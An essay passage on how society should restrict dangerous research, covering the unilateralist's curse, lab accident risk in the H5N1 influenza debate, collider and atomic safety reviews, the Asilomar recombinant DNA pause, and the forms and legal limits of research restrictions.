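Under moral deference, scientists keep their own opinions but let a group or a rule decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the unilateralist's curse. More practically, scientists could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if a majority would probably approve. In the worked example, a majority of the ten scientists would favour the harmful publication only about 0.2 per cent of the time. American microbiologists used a form of moral deference in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines.

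The curse therefore justifies a joint decision by everyone able to act, or by a body with authority over them all. It gives no reason to expect that they should refuse. A national rule may not be enough, because if scientists in several countries have the same finding, the most permissive country decides the outcome. The argument is much weaker for an experiment that needs many governments' money and consent, because those governments have already decided jointly.

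### Objections to the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses a result from the theory of jury voting to argue that rational people wouldn't simply act on their own estimates. A scientist's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. But if the others have all chosen silence, they probably formed unfavourable impressions, which is evidence against publishing. A rational scientist would therefore hesitate even with a favourable impression of their own. They would not always stay silent, though, because if everyone did that, silence would not be evidence of anyone's opinion. The stable outcome is that a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time.

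In the essay's example, 15 scientists have impressions that are right 75 per cent of the time, and good and bad findings are equally likely. Its equations give each scientist with a favourable impression a 15 per cent chance of publishing. The table shows how often the group would then make each kind of mistake.

| How the scientists decide | Harmful finding published | Good finding withheld |
|---|---|---|
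| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Rational adjustment more than halves the number of harmful publications, but a vote does far better. The adjustment also requires everyone to know how many others have the finding and to trust them to reason the same way. The essay cites a study of federal auctions in which firms dealt very rationally with the similar problem of overbidding. But firms that bid regularly can learn from their mistakes, whereas a scientist may face a dangerous finding only once.

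Another objection is that scientists' judgments are not independent, since people who trained together and read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten scientists in the first example all made exactly the same error, the chance of publication would be 16 per cent, the same as for one scientist. If half the variance in their errors were shared, it would be about 54 per cent. The curse is therefore weaker in a close-knit field, but shared errors also make the remedies less useful, because a majority can be wrong together. Including people from other disciplines in the vote would help.

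The historical objection comes partly from Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that much of what people now see as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. A working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admits that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, adds other examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

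Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than the ones who did damage. They add that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse happened to offset their deference, which has probably weakened now that scientists win honours for originality. They also argue that the answer depends on who gets a vote, since Ellsberg might have won if the American public had been able to vote on the Pentagon Papers.

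These replies don't fully answer the objection for science in general, but it is weaker for dangerous findings, because a group can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, makes a similar distinction between fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later stage would catch a mistake.

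### How small accident risks add up

Suppose a laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an accident that starts a pandemic. It would probably never have one, and its staff could honestly describe it as safe. But if 20 such laboratories work for ten years, or 200 laboratory-years in total, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the annual risk for each laboratory were 0.01 per cent, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

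Twenty is a plausible number. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that in 2017, 14 laboratories were working with dangerous bird flu viruses that scientists had modified to spread through the air between mammals. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) calculated that if ten American laboratories did these experiments for ten years, there would be a nearly 20 per cent chance of at least one infection among staff, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*. Most such infections would not start a pandemic.

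Accumulated risk justifies a limit on the total amount of work. A regulator who would accept a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic over a decade could allow about ten laboratory-years at a risk of 0.1 per cent each, or one laboratory for the whole decade. If safer methods reduced the annual risk to 0.01 per cent, the same limit would allow ten laboratories. Committees that consider one application at a time can't enforce this limit, because each project adds only a little to the total.

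The calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that every laboratory is equally risky. If two careless laboratories accounted for most of the danger, closing them would do more good than limiting the rest.

### The dispute over altered influenza viruses

In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Estimates of the annual risk from such experiments have differed by a factor of tens of millions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and roughly estimated the risk. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where he had altered the H5N1 virus. Both used the same American accident records from 2004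 to 2010.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years, in laboratories at the second-highest safety level | None from viruses in 70,000 person-years |
| Reduction for special safeguards | None | 10-fold for sealed cabinets, training and similar measures; 65% for vaccination; 80% for antiviral drugs |
| Chance of an infection in one laboratory per year | 0.2% | Less than 1 in 1 million, with ten staff |
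| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Chance of an infection that spreads, per laboratory per year | 0.01–0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread is much lower because he also assumed that vaccinated and treated staff would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 people to one at most, and that viruses adapted to ferrets would spread half as well between humans.

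Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated how many people a pandemic would kill. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. If 1 to 60 per cent of those infected died, the toll would be 20 million to 1.6 billion people, according to the corrected figures in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015). The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier considered the assumed death rates unrealistic, partly because doctors may miss mild cases of H5N1, which would make the virus look deadlier than it is.

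In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give some credit for special safeguards, but they called several of Fouchier's factors arbitrary, including the tenfold reduction, for which he had no data. They also argued that some of the recorded infections happened to staff who already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for those measures counted the benefit twice. They thought vaccination and drugs would probably make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, whereas Fouchier had used a factor of 100.

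Their most important objection concerns accidents that bypass the safeguards. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material from a secure laboratory to another laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The secure laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff can't protect people who handle the material elsewhere.

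Fouchier's figure is hard to defend because he treats the safeguards as if they would fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the infection. If one infection in 20 went unnoticed, the two together could reduce the total risk by at most a factor of 20, however well they worked in the other cases. Fouchier has a better point about the records. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 infections reported from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. However, none of them involved a virus, so they are a poor guide to influenza.

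Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their estimate might be too high, including the extra precautions in most laboratories that do this work. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm hired by the National Institutes of Health, later estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Five laboratories at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Both are far above Fouchier's estimate. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more basic research on laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017). Such research would help to replace assumed factors with measured ones.

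### Harm to outsiders and credit for being first

Society lets a few laboratory workers risk infection for useful science. As an article in Scientific American argues, experiments that create potential pandemic viruses are different because they put the whole world's population at risk. In a population of 7 billion, ten laboratory workers are one person in every 700 million. They would face a higher risk than most people because they would be infected first, but almost all the expected harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

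Normally, the threat of having to pay compensation encourages people to take care. But no laboratory could pay for the deaths of 20 million people, so this threat would have little effect on the choice between a risky experiment and a safer one.

A successful experiment may help everyone, but the researchers who run it get most of the credit, especially if they are first. Suppose two laboratories are close to the same result. The first to publish would get 10 units of credit, or each would get 5 if they published together. Both would like to spend a year checking whether the work is safe. If one waits and the other doesn't, the one that waits gets nothing. If neither waits, each gets 5 and the public bears the extra risk. If a rule makes both wait, each still gets 5 and the public is safer.

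Honest researchers who compete for credit could welcome a restriction that they wouldn't adopt alone. But the rule has to cover all the serious competitors, or someone it doesn't cover will get the credit instead. A scientist who cares only about the public good may also race to finish first if they think a rival laboratory is less careful.

Lipsitch and Galvani appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the Nazi medical trials. They interpret it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently outweigh the risk and no safer method could achieve them. The code was written for participants in medical experiments, but there is a strong argument for extending it to bystanders, because they have not consented and can't withdraw.

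One reply is that the public also faces risks if the research doesn't happen. Fouchier points out that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and thinks the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is probably true, but it supports the experiments only if they would make a natural pandemic less likely or less deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the experiments should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, for example in vaccine development or safer virology. They also noticed a tension in Fouchier's position, because if viruses adapted to ferrets are much less dangerous to humans, the experiments are safer but also a less reliable guide to which wild viruses threaten humans.

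Uncompensated harm to outsiders justifies asking researchers to show that no safer method would work, but it doesn't justify restricting an experiment that endangers only informed volunteers on the staff.

### Reviewing one's own experiment

Specialists usually judge the safety of their own experiments because few other people understand the work, but they are also the people who most want it to go ahead. Armstrong observes that influenza researchers, when challenged, relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and naturally defended their own field. Opponents of an experiment can be biased too, since they may have staked their reputations on the claim that it is dangerous.

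In 1942, during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen.

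Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. They compared the energy fusion would produce in hot air with the energy the air would lose by radiation. Even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the air would lose more energy than it gained, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

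"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is dated August 1946, about a year after the first bomb test. Earlier calculations had satisfied the project's leaders that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the people who checked them were building the bomb, in secret and during a war, and no outsider could examine the argument or delay the test. Their conclusion was right, but scientists at the same laboratory misjudged the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

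Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, later led to similar fears. People worried that a collision might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing such collisions on the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them.

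Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists used this argument to calculate that the risk from strangelets was less than 2 in a billion per year. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because, even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the experiment was apparently safe, although the original argument had not shown it.

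The review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was more robust because it used three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped those made by cosmic rays, with no ill effects. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Mangano worked at CERN, which runs the collider, so the review still came partly from an interested party.

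### When the safety analysis may be wrong

A very small probability in a safety report can give false confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not. The full probability is then:

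P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

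Serious mistakes are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation had around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 per cent. By comparison, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster, which is so small that only the chance of a mistake matters.

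The same formula applies to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that his analysis is badly wrong, and that if it is, the annual risk is 0.01 per cent, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The overall annual risk would then be about one in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his figure. If the chance that he is badly wrong is one in ten, which seems more reasonable given their criticisms, the overall risk is about one in 100,000.

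Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own argument could be wrong, but even a 10 per cent chance that it is right would raise the estimated risk in their example from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

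The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that chance of disaster would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without evidence, but they had no evidence for a higher one either. A mistake in a proof of safety is not in itself a reason to expect a disaster. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the strangelet calculation, for example, the estimated risk went down. The formula is therefore better at showing that a safety review is inadequate than at showing that an experiment is dangerous.

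To improve an inadequate review, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that reviewers look for independent arguments, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. Lipsitch and Inglesby similarly want people without a personal stake to direct risk assessments. Specialists would still have to explain the work and answer questions, but someone else should decide whether the answers are good enough, and should be able to delay the experiment until they are.

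## Choosing the form of restriction

Letting an outside reviewer delay an experiment is one of the mildest restrictions available. Governments and funders can also attach conditions to grants, license laboratories, withhold papers from publication, and pause or permanently ban a type of research. A stricter restriction isn't always better. Halting experiments won't stop people from using a method that has already been published. Rules about publication also don't prevent a virus from leaving the laboratory.

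### Six instruments

| Instrument | Irreversible step it can block | Ground that best supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of each project | The experiment | Researchers usually judge the safety of their own work | Delay and paperwork for many harmless projects |
| Funding conditions | The experiment, for anyone who needs the money | Outsiders bear most of the harm, so researchers should show that no safer method would do | Useful projects that nobody else will pay for |
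| Licensing of people or facilities | The escape or theft of dangerous material | Small accident risks add up, and a regulator can cap the number of licences | Inspections, background checks and fewer collaborators |
| Limits on publication | The spread of a method | One optimist can release a finding on behalf of everyone | Slower correction of errors and slower work on defences |
| Moratorium | The experiment and all later steps, for a time | Waiting may bring information, and a common halt removes the race for credit | The benefits lost during the halt |
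| Permanent ban | The experiment and all later steps | The expected harm exceeds the benefit, and no study is likely to change that | All the benefits, including those nobody has foreseen |

Prior review fails when no committee is responsible for reviewing a project. American universities have separate committees for hazardous organisms, animal experiments and human participants. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, mentions a 2005 paper on how a terrorist could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. None of the three committees would have reviewed it. Resnik still expects such committees to be among the most effective safeguards, because most institutions already have them, but he concedes that nobody knows how often they notice dual-use risks.

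Funders have more power than reviewers, because a university that ignores funders' conditions loses money. Resnik thinks universities seldom set up ethical oversight without a legal or financial threat. *The Idea of Precaution*, which deals with environmental biotechnology, argues that precaution may be necessary as early as the funding appraisal if it is scientifically plausible that a project could do serious damage. But a funding condition binds only those who want the money, and a company or a rich donor can pay for the same work.

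Licensing can cover private laboratories too, but regulators need a list of what requires a licence, and new research can involve things not yet on it. When scientists published their reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, the virus was not yet on the American list of agents that only approved people may handle. The background checks for those agents have also raised fears of racial or ethnic discrimination.

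Limits on publication depend on editors, few of whom have prepared for the task. Resnik and two colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 biomedical journals, and 155 replied. Of those, fewer than 8 per cent had a written policy on dual-use research, and some editors had never heard of the term. An earlier survey of 28 major life-science journals found that a quarter had a policy. A journal that rejects a paper also can't stop another from printing it. In 2005 an American advisory board voted unanimously in favour of publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and the editor of *Science* said that he would have ignored a vote against it.

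A moratorium can outlast its stated term. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and the pause lasted a year. The most serious objections are to permanent bans, and they concern the value of free inquiry and the way legislatures work.

### Freedom of inquiry

Free inquiry leads to discoveries that nobody could have planned. The discovery of insulin began in 1889, when two German scientists experimented on the pancreas to learn about digestion. In the 1960s, few people expected research on bacterial enzymes to give biologists the tools for cutting and splicing DNA. A committee that weighed only foreseeable benefits would have seen little to lose in stopping either project.

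Most rules on research in the United States govern how, where and when people do it, and few forbid a line of inquiry. A 1985 directive from President Reagan made it government policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and later administrations kept to it. But a president can change that policy, and it is uncertain whether the Constitution would then protect research.

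The First Amendment protects speech, and some lawyers argue that it must also protect research, because research gives people something to say. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court compared researchers who gather information to the press. The comparison gives scientists limited support, because the Court was refusing to excuse journalists from testifying before grand juries. An experiment is also both an act and a form of expression, so a court could let anyone write about a virus and still let the government decide who may build it. Constitutional objections are therefore probably strongest against limits on publication and weakest against licences for laboratories.

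International law gives scientists' freedom more explicit support. Bloche (2003) recounts in *Rogue Science* how the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights considered a Soviet proposal to commit science to progress, democracy and peace. Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, warned that such aims could become a "pretext for the enslavement of science", and the drafters left them out. They knew how totalitarian governments had treated science. The Nazis had used racial theory to present Aryan superiority as progress. Soviet authorities endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, even long after other scientists had disproved it.

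Bloche thinks this protection has a drawback, because the resulting law doesn't address scientists' responsibility for the effects of their work. He would address it through scientists' self-restraint, and expects government restrictions on the content of research to generally do more harm than good. He thinks scientists should hold back when misuse could cause large-scale harm and there are strong grounds to believe that an enemy is willing and able to cause it. That test is too narrow for irreversible consequences, because it leaves out laboratory accidents.

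Freedom of inquiry can't be absolute, because it would then allow scientists to experiment on people without their consent. But it is still a reason to choose the narrowest restriction that prevents the irreversible step. It also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to forbid all research on a question, rather than one dangerous method of answering it.

### Five problems with forbidding research

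Even when a ban is justified in principle, a legislature may be unable to write or maintain a good one. Five problems recur, and some have better answers than others.

Scientists can move to a country that allows their work, as some embryonic stem cell researchers did. An international ban would prevent this, but governments struggle to agree on one. At the United Nations, every country on record wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby. The attempt at a ban failed because governments disagreed about whether to include therapeutic cloning, which produces embryonic cells for medical use. A partial solution is to restrict only what nearly everyone opposes. A national rule can also delay the research if few other countries have the necessary skills or equipment.

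Legislators often define scientific terms badly. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, using at least 14 different definitions. Bills in five states described a process more like growing a plant from a cutting, so they failed to cover the technique that had produced Dolly but apparently made it a crime to have identical twins. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed a measure on genetically modified organisms that defined DNA as a protein. A legislature can avoid such mistakes by stating the outcome it wants to prevent and leaving the technical definitions to an expert agency that can revise them.

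Nobody can predict where research will lead, so a ban may prevent a valuable discovery, perhaps even the remedy for the danger that prompted the ban. This objection has no complete answer, but research can also produce dangerous surprises, as it did for the Australian mousepox team. A temporary limit on one kind of experiment sacrifices less than a ban on a whole field, because scientists can try other methods and resume the restricted experiments later.

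Laws often stay in force after the science behind them has changed. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, when people thought such substances were rare. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, which it did in 1996. An expiry date is a good answer to this problem because the restriction then ends unless the legislature renews it.

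Politicians may use a restriction for other purposes. Almost everyone supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but some members of Congress refused to pass one unless it also covered therapeutic cloning. Others attacked NIH grants for research on sexuality, using a list that a conservative advocacy group had compiled. An independent agency with narrow powers would be less exposed to such pressure, but also less accountable to voters. Scientists have interests of their own, so leaving the decision to them wouldn't be neutral.

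These problems count heavily against criminal laws that forbid a broad field indefinitely, but much less against a licence or funding condition that an agency can amend. Many critics of legal bans prefer professional codes and voluntary standards, which scientists can revise quickly. A bad reputation also follows a scientist abroad, where a national law usually doesn't apply. But codes and standards work only if scientists accept some responsibility for what happens to their results.

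### Responsibility before any misuse

In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) argues that a scientist can be at fault before anyone misuses a discovery, much as a lawyer who lies deserves blame even if the lie harms nobody. American rules on research with human participants rest on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Koepsell wants scientists to apply the same principles to all of humanity, because everyone is in effect a subject of an experiment that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

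Koepsell's main real example is smallpox. By 1977 a vaccination campaign had eliminated the disease in nature, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept stocks of the virus, and some scientists argued against destroying them. Researchers now justify work on smallpox partly by the danger that someone will use it as a weapon. Koepsell finds this circular, since the danger exists only because people kept the virus. His objection has become weaker as laboratories have learned to build viruses from published genetic sequences, because destroying the stocks would no longer remove the danger completely.

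Scientists often defend dangerous work by saying that someone else will do it eventually. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because it would justify any research. He proposes that scientists go ahead only if L + P > R, where L is the likelihood that others will discover and use the result independently, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, and R is the risk. He scores smallpox research at 70 for L, 10 for P and 90 for R, so it fails the test by 10 points. He scores ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, at 99, 0 and 100, so it fails by one point.

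That narrow margin exposes a flaw in the formula. If others were certain to discover ice-nine, L would be 100, and a benefit of 1 would justify the research, although the world would still have no defence. The likelihood of independent discovery matters only if early research would reduce the harm that follows. A better formula would multiply L by the harm that early research could prevent, add any other benefits, and compare the total with the harm that the research might cause. With no possible defence and no other benefit, research on ice-nine would then be unjustified, however likely others were to discover it.

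Many scientists have denied that they need to make such assessments. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Douglas (2014) calls this attitude scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, and asks whether any version of it is defensible.

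Douglas begins by comparing knowledge with other tools. Most people think that an arms manufacturer should consider how customers will use its weapons, and that a company selling household chemicals should consider whether buyers will make illegal drugs. Anyone who exempts scientists has to explain why knowledge is different. Knowledge may be valuable for its own sake, but that would justify the exemption only if this value outweighed everything else. In that case, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only to the extent that they help science. The uses of knowledge are also uncertain, but a government considering whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war faces great uncertainty too, and few people think it may ignore what the rebels might do.

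Douglas gives two reasons to reject a more promising defence, that scientists can leave the consequences to regulators. The defence compares scientists to lawyers, who argue for their clients and rely on the legal system to produce a just verdict. Scientists would pursue the truth while a specialist agency assessed the dangers, probably with more expertise and less duplicated effort. The first problem is that this depends on regulators doing their part, but most research ethics committees consider how scientists treat participants and not how others might use the results, and most funders don't ask about misuse. The second is that even with good regulators, a quick check by scientists in the few cases where the danger is clear and severe would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. Dual-use problems usually arise in those cases, so scientists can't avoid them by relying on regulators.

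The remaining excuse is that one person's restraint achieves nothing. Douglas replies that any participant in the 2012 pause on H5N1 research could have abandoned it, so each one who kept to it helped to delay the research for up to a year. However, the pause is better evidence for collective restraint, because the participants included the groups that had made the new viruses, and each knew that the others had publicly promised to stop. A single scientist who stopped in private would have had less effect.

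Science academies in more than 60 countries supported a 2005 statement endorsing a duty of restraint, but the duty as worded rules out almost no research. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes the statement.

According to that article, the statement obliges scientists to consider the foreseeable consequences of their work and to refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". Dual-use research by definition has beneficial uses, so the second obligation never rules it out.

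### The record of self-regulation

Even scientists who accept these duties need some way to hold one another to them, and professional codes seldom provide it. The American Society for Microbiology's code obliges members to discourage the use of microbes as weapons, but a microbiologist disciplined by the society can keep working, whereas a lawyer who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise. Training has limits as well. Resnik cites studies in which research ethics courses improved scientists' knowledge but not their behaviour, though none of them tested training on dual-use risks.

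Resnik thinks there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion about self-regulation. He counts recombinant DNA research as a success, because scientists adopted safety rules before any known disaster, but says self-regulation failed in research on human participants. From 1932 to 1972, American researchers in the Tuskegee study observed 399 black men with untreated syphilis without telling them they were in a study, and took steps to keep them from receiving penicillin. Congress passed a law to protect participants only after such abuses became public.

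Resnik expects governments to impose strict controls on dual-use research too if scientists don't regulate themselves and a tragedy follows. For most risks, a society can tolerate imposing controls only after a tragedy, though the victims suffer terribly. This is a poor way to manage an irreversible risk, because the harm from the first failure may be impossible to undo.

### The recombinant DNA pause

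In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA might escape the laboratory and spread new diseases. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Several signatories were leaders in the technique, so they were giving up work of their own. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied.

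About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They had little new evidence about whether bacteria carrying recombinant DNA were dangerous, but they had a plan for working with them safely. Scientists would match their precautions to the estimated risk, using physical barriers, good laboratory practice, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

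This agreement ended the general pause after about seven months. In 1976 the NIH turned the approach into guidelines for the research it funded, and required institutions to set up biosafety committees. The voluntary moratorium thus led to prior review and funding conditions. Resnik notes that scientists without NIH money often followed the guidelines too, and that the field's safety record is excellent. We can't tell from that record how much the pause achieved, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

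The pause was valuable more because it gave scientists time to agree on a safeguard than because of what they learned about the hazard. The safeguard would reduce the harm if the bacteria proved dangerous. A regulator should count both benefits when deciding whether a pause is worthwhile.

Critics doubt Asilomar is a good general model. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on public money. A company with investors and a patent at stake would have more reason to continue its research. The participants were also judging their own field, and they concentrated on accidents and largely left aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions. Other critics think the scientists alarmed the public about a danger that was never real.

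The most important difference is that biologists could keep a bacterium's escape from being irreversible by weakening the organism so that it would die outside the laboratory, but nobody can make the publication of a method reversible. Asilomar is therefore a useful precedent for experiments whose main danger is the escape of an organism, but a poor one for research whose main danger is the knowledge it produces.

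### The terms of a moratorium

A moratorium should be defined by a list of experiments or a dangerous property, not by the name of a field. The 1974 letter listed two kinds of experiment, and the 2012 influenza pause covered viruses that would be more transmissible in mammals. Both left scientists free to do related work that might be safer and more informative. A moratorium also has to specify whom it covers, since a pause in government funding, like the American one of 2014, does not restrict private research.

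The organisers should also state the questions that the pause is meant to answer. These should be questions that scientists can test, such as "Can this weakened strain survive in the human gut?" "Is this research safe?" is too vague for any study to settle. For each question, the organisers should specify in the terms who will do the work, who will pay for it, and which results would justify lifting the pause, tightening it or making it permanent. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the proposal is in effect a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

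Researchers shouldn't be the only people who decide when a restriction on their work ends. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city and appointed a panel of residents with no special training in the subject to examine them. The panel questioned scientists on both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The case suggests that outsiders can make such decisions if experts explain the evidence and answer their questions.

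A moratorium needs an end date and a rule for what happens if the deciding body hasn't reached a decision by then. Opponents can wait out a halt that lapses automatically, but letting it continue by default may create a ban that nobody voted for. A reasonable compromise is for the halt to expire unless the body renews it for a fixed period. It could do so only if a study named in the moratorium's terms is still under way or has found a hazard that existing safeguards can't control.

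## What nuclear control restricts and how well it has worked

Governments have restricted nuclear weapons technology for about eighty years, and people who propose to halt a line of research often cite this as proof that governments can restrict a dangerous technology. But very little of what governments restrict is research. The controls apply mainly to uranium and plutonium, the plants that produce them, test explosions, and the number of weapons that states deploy. Physicists in most countries may study fission, publish their results and teach the subject. The main restrictions on research itself have been a campaign by physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep their own results secret, and an American law on nuclear information.

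### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then proposed.

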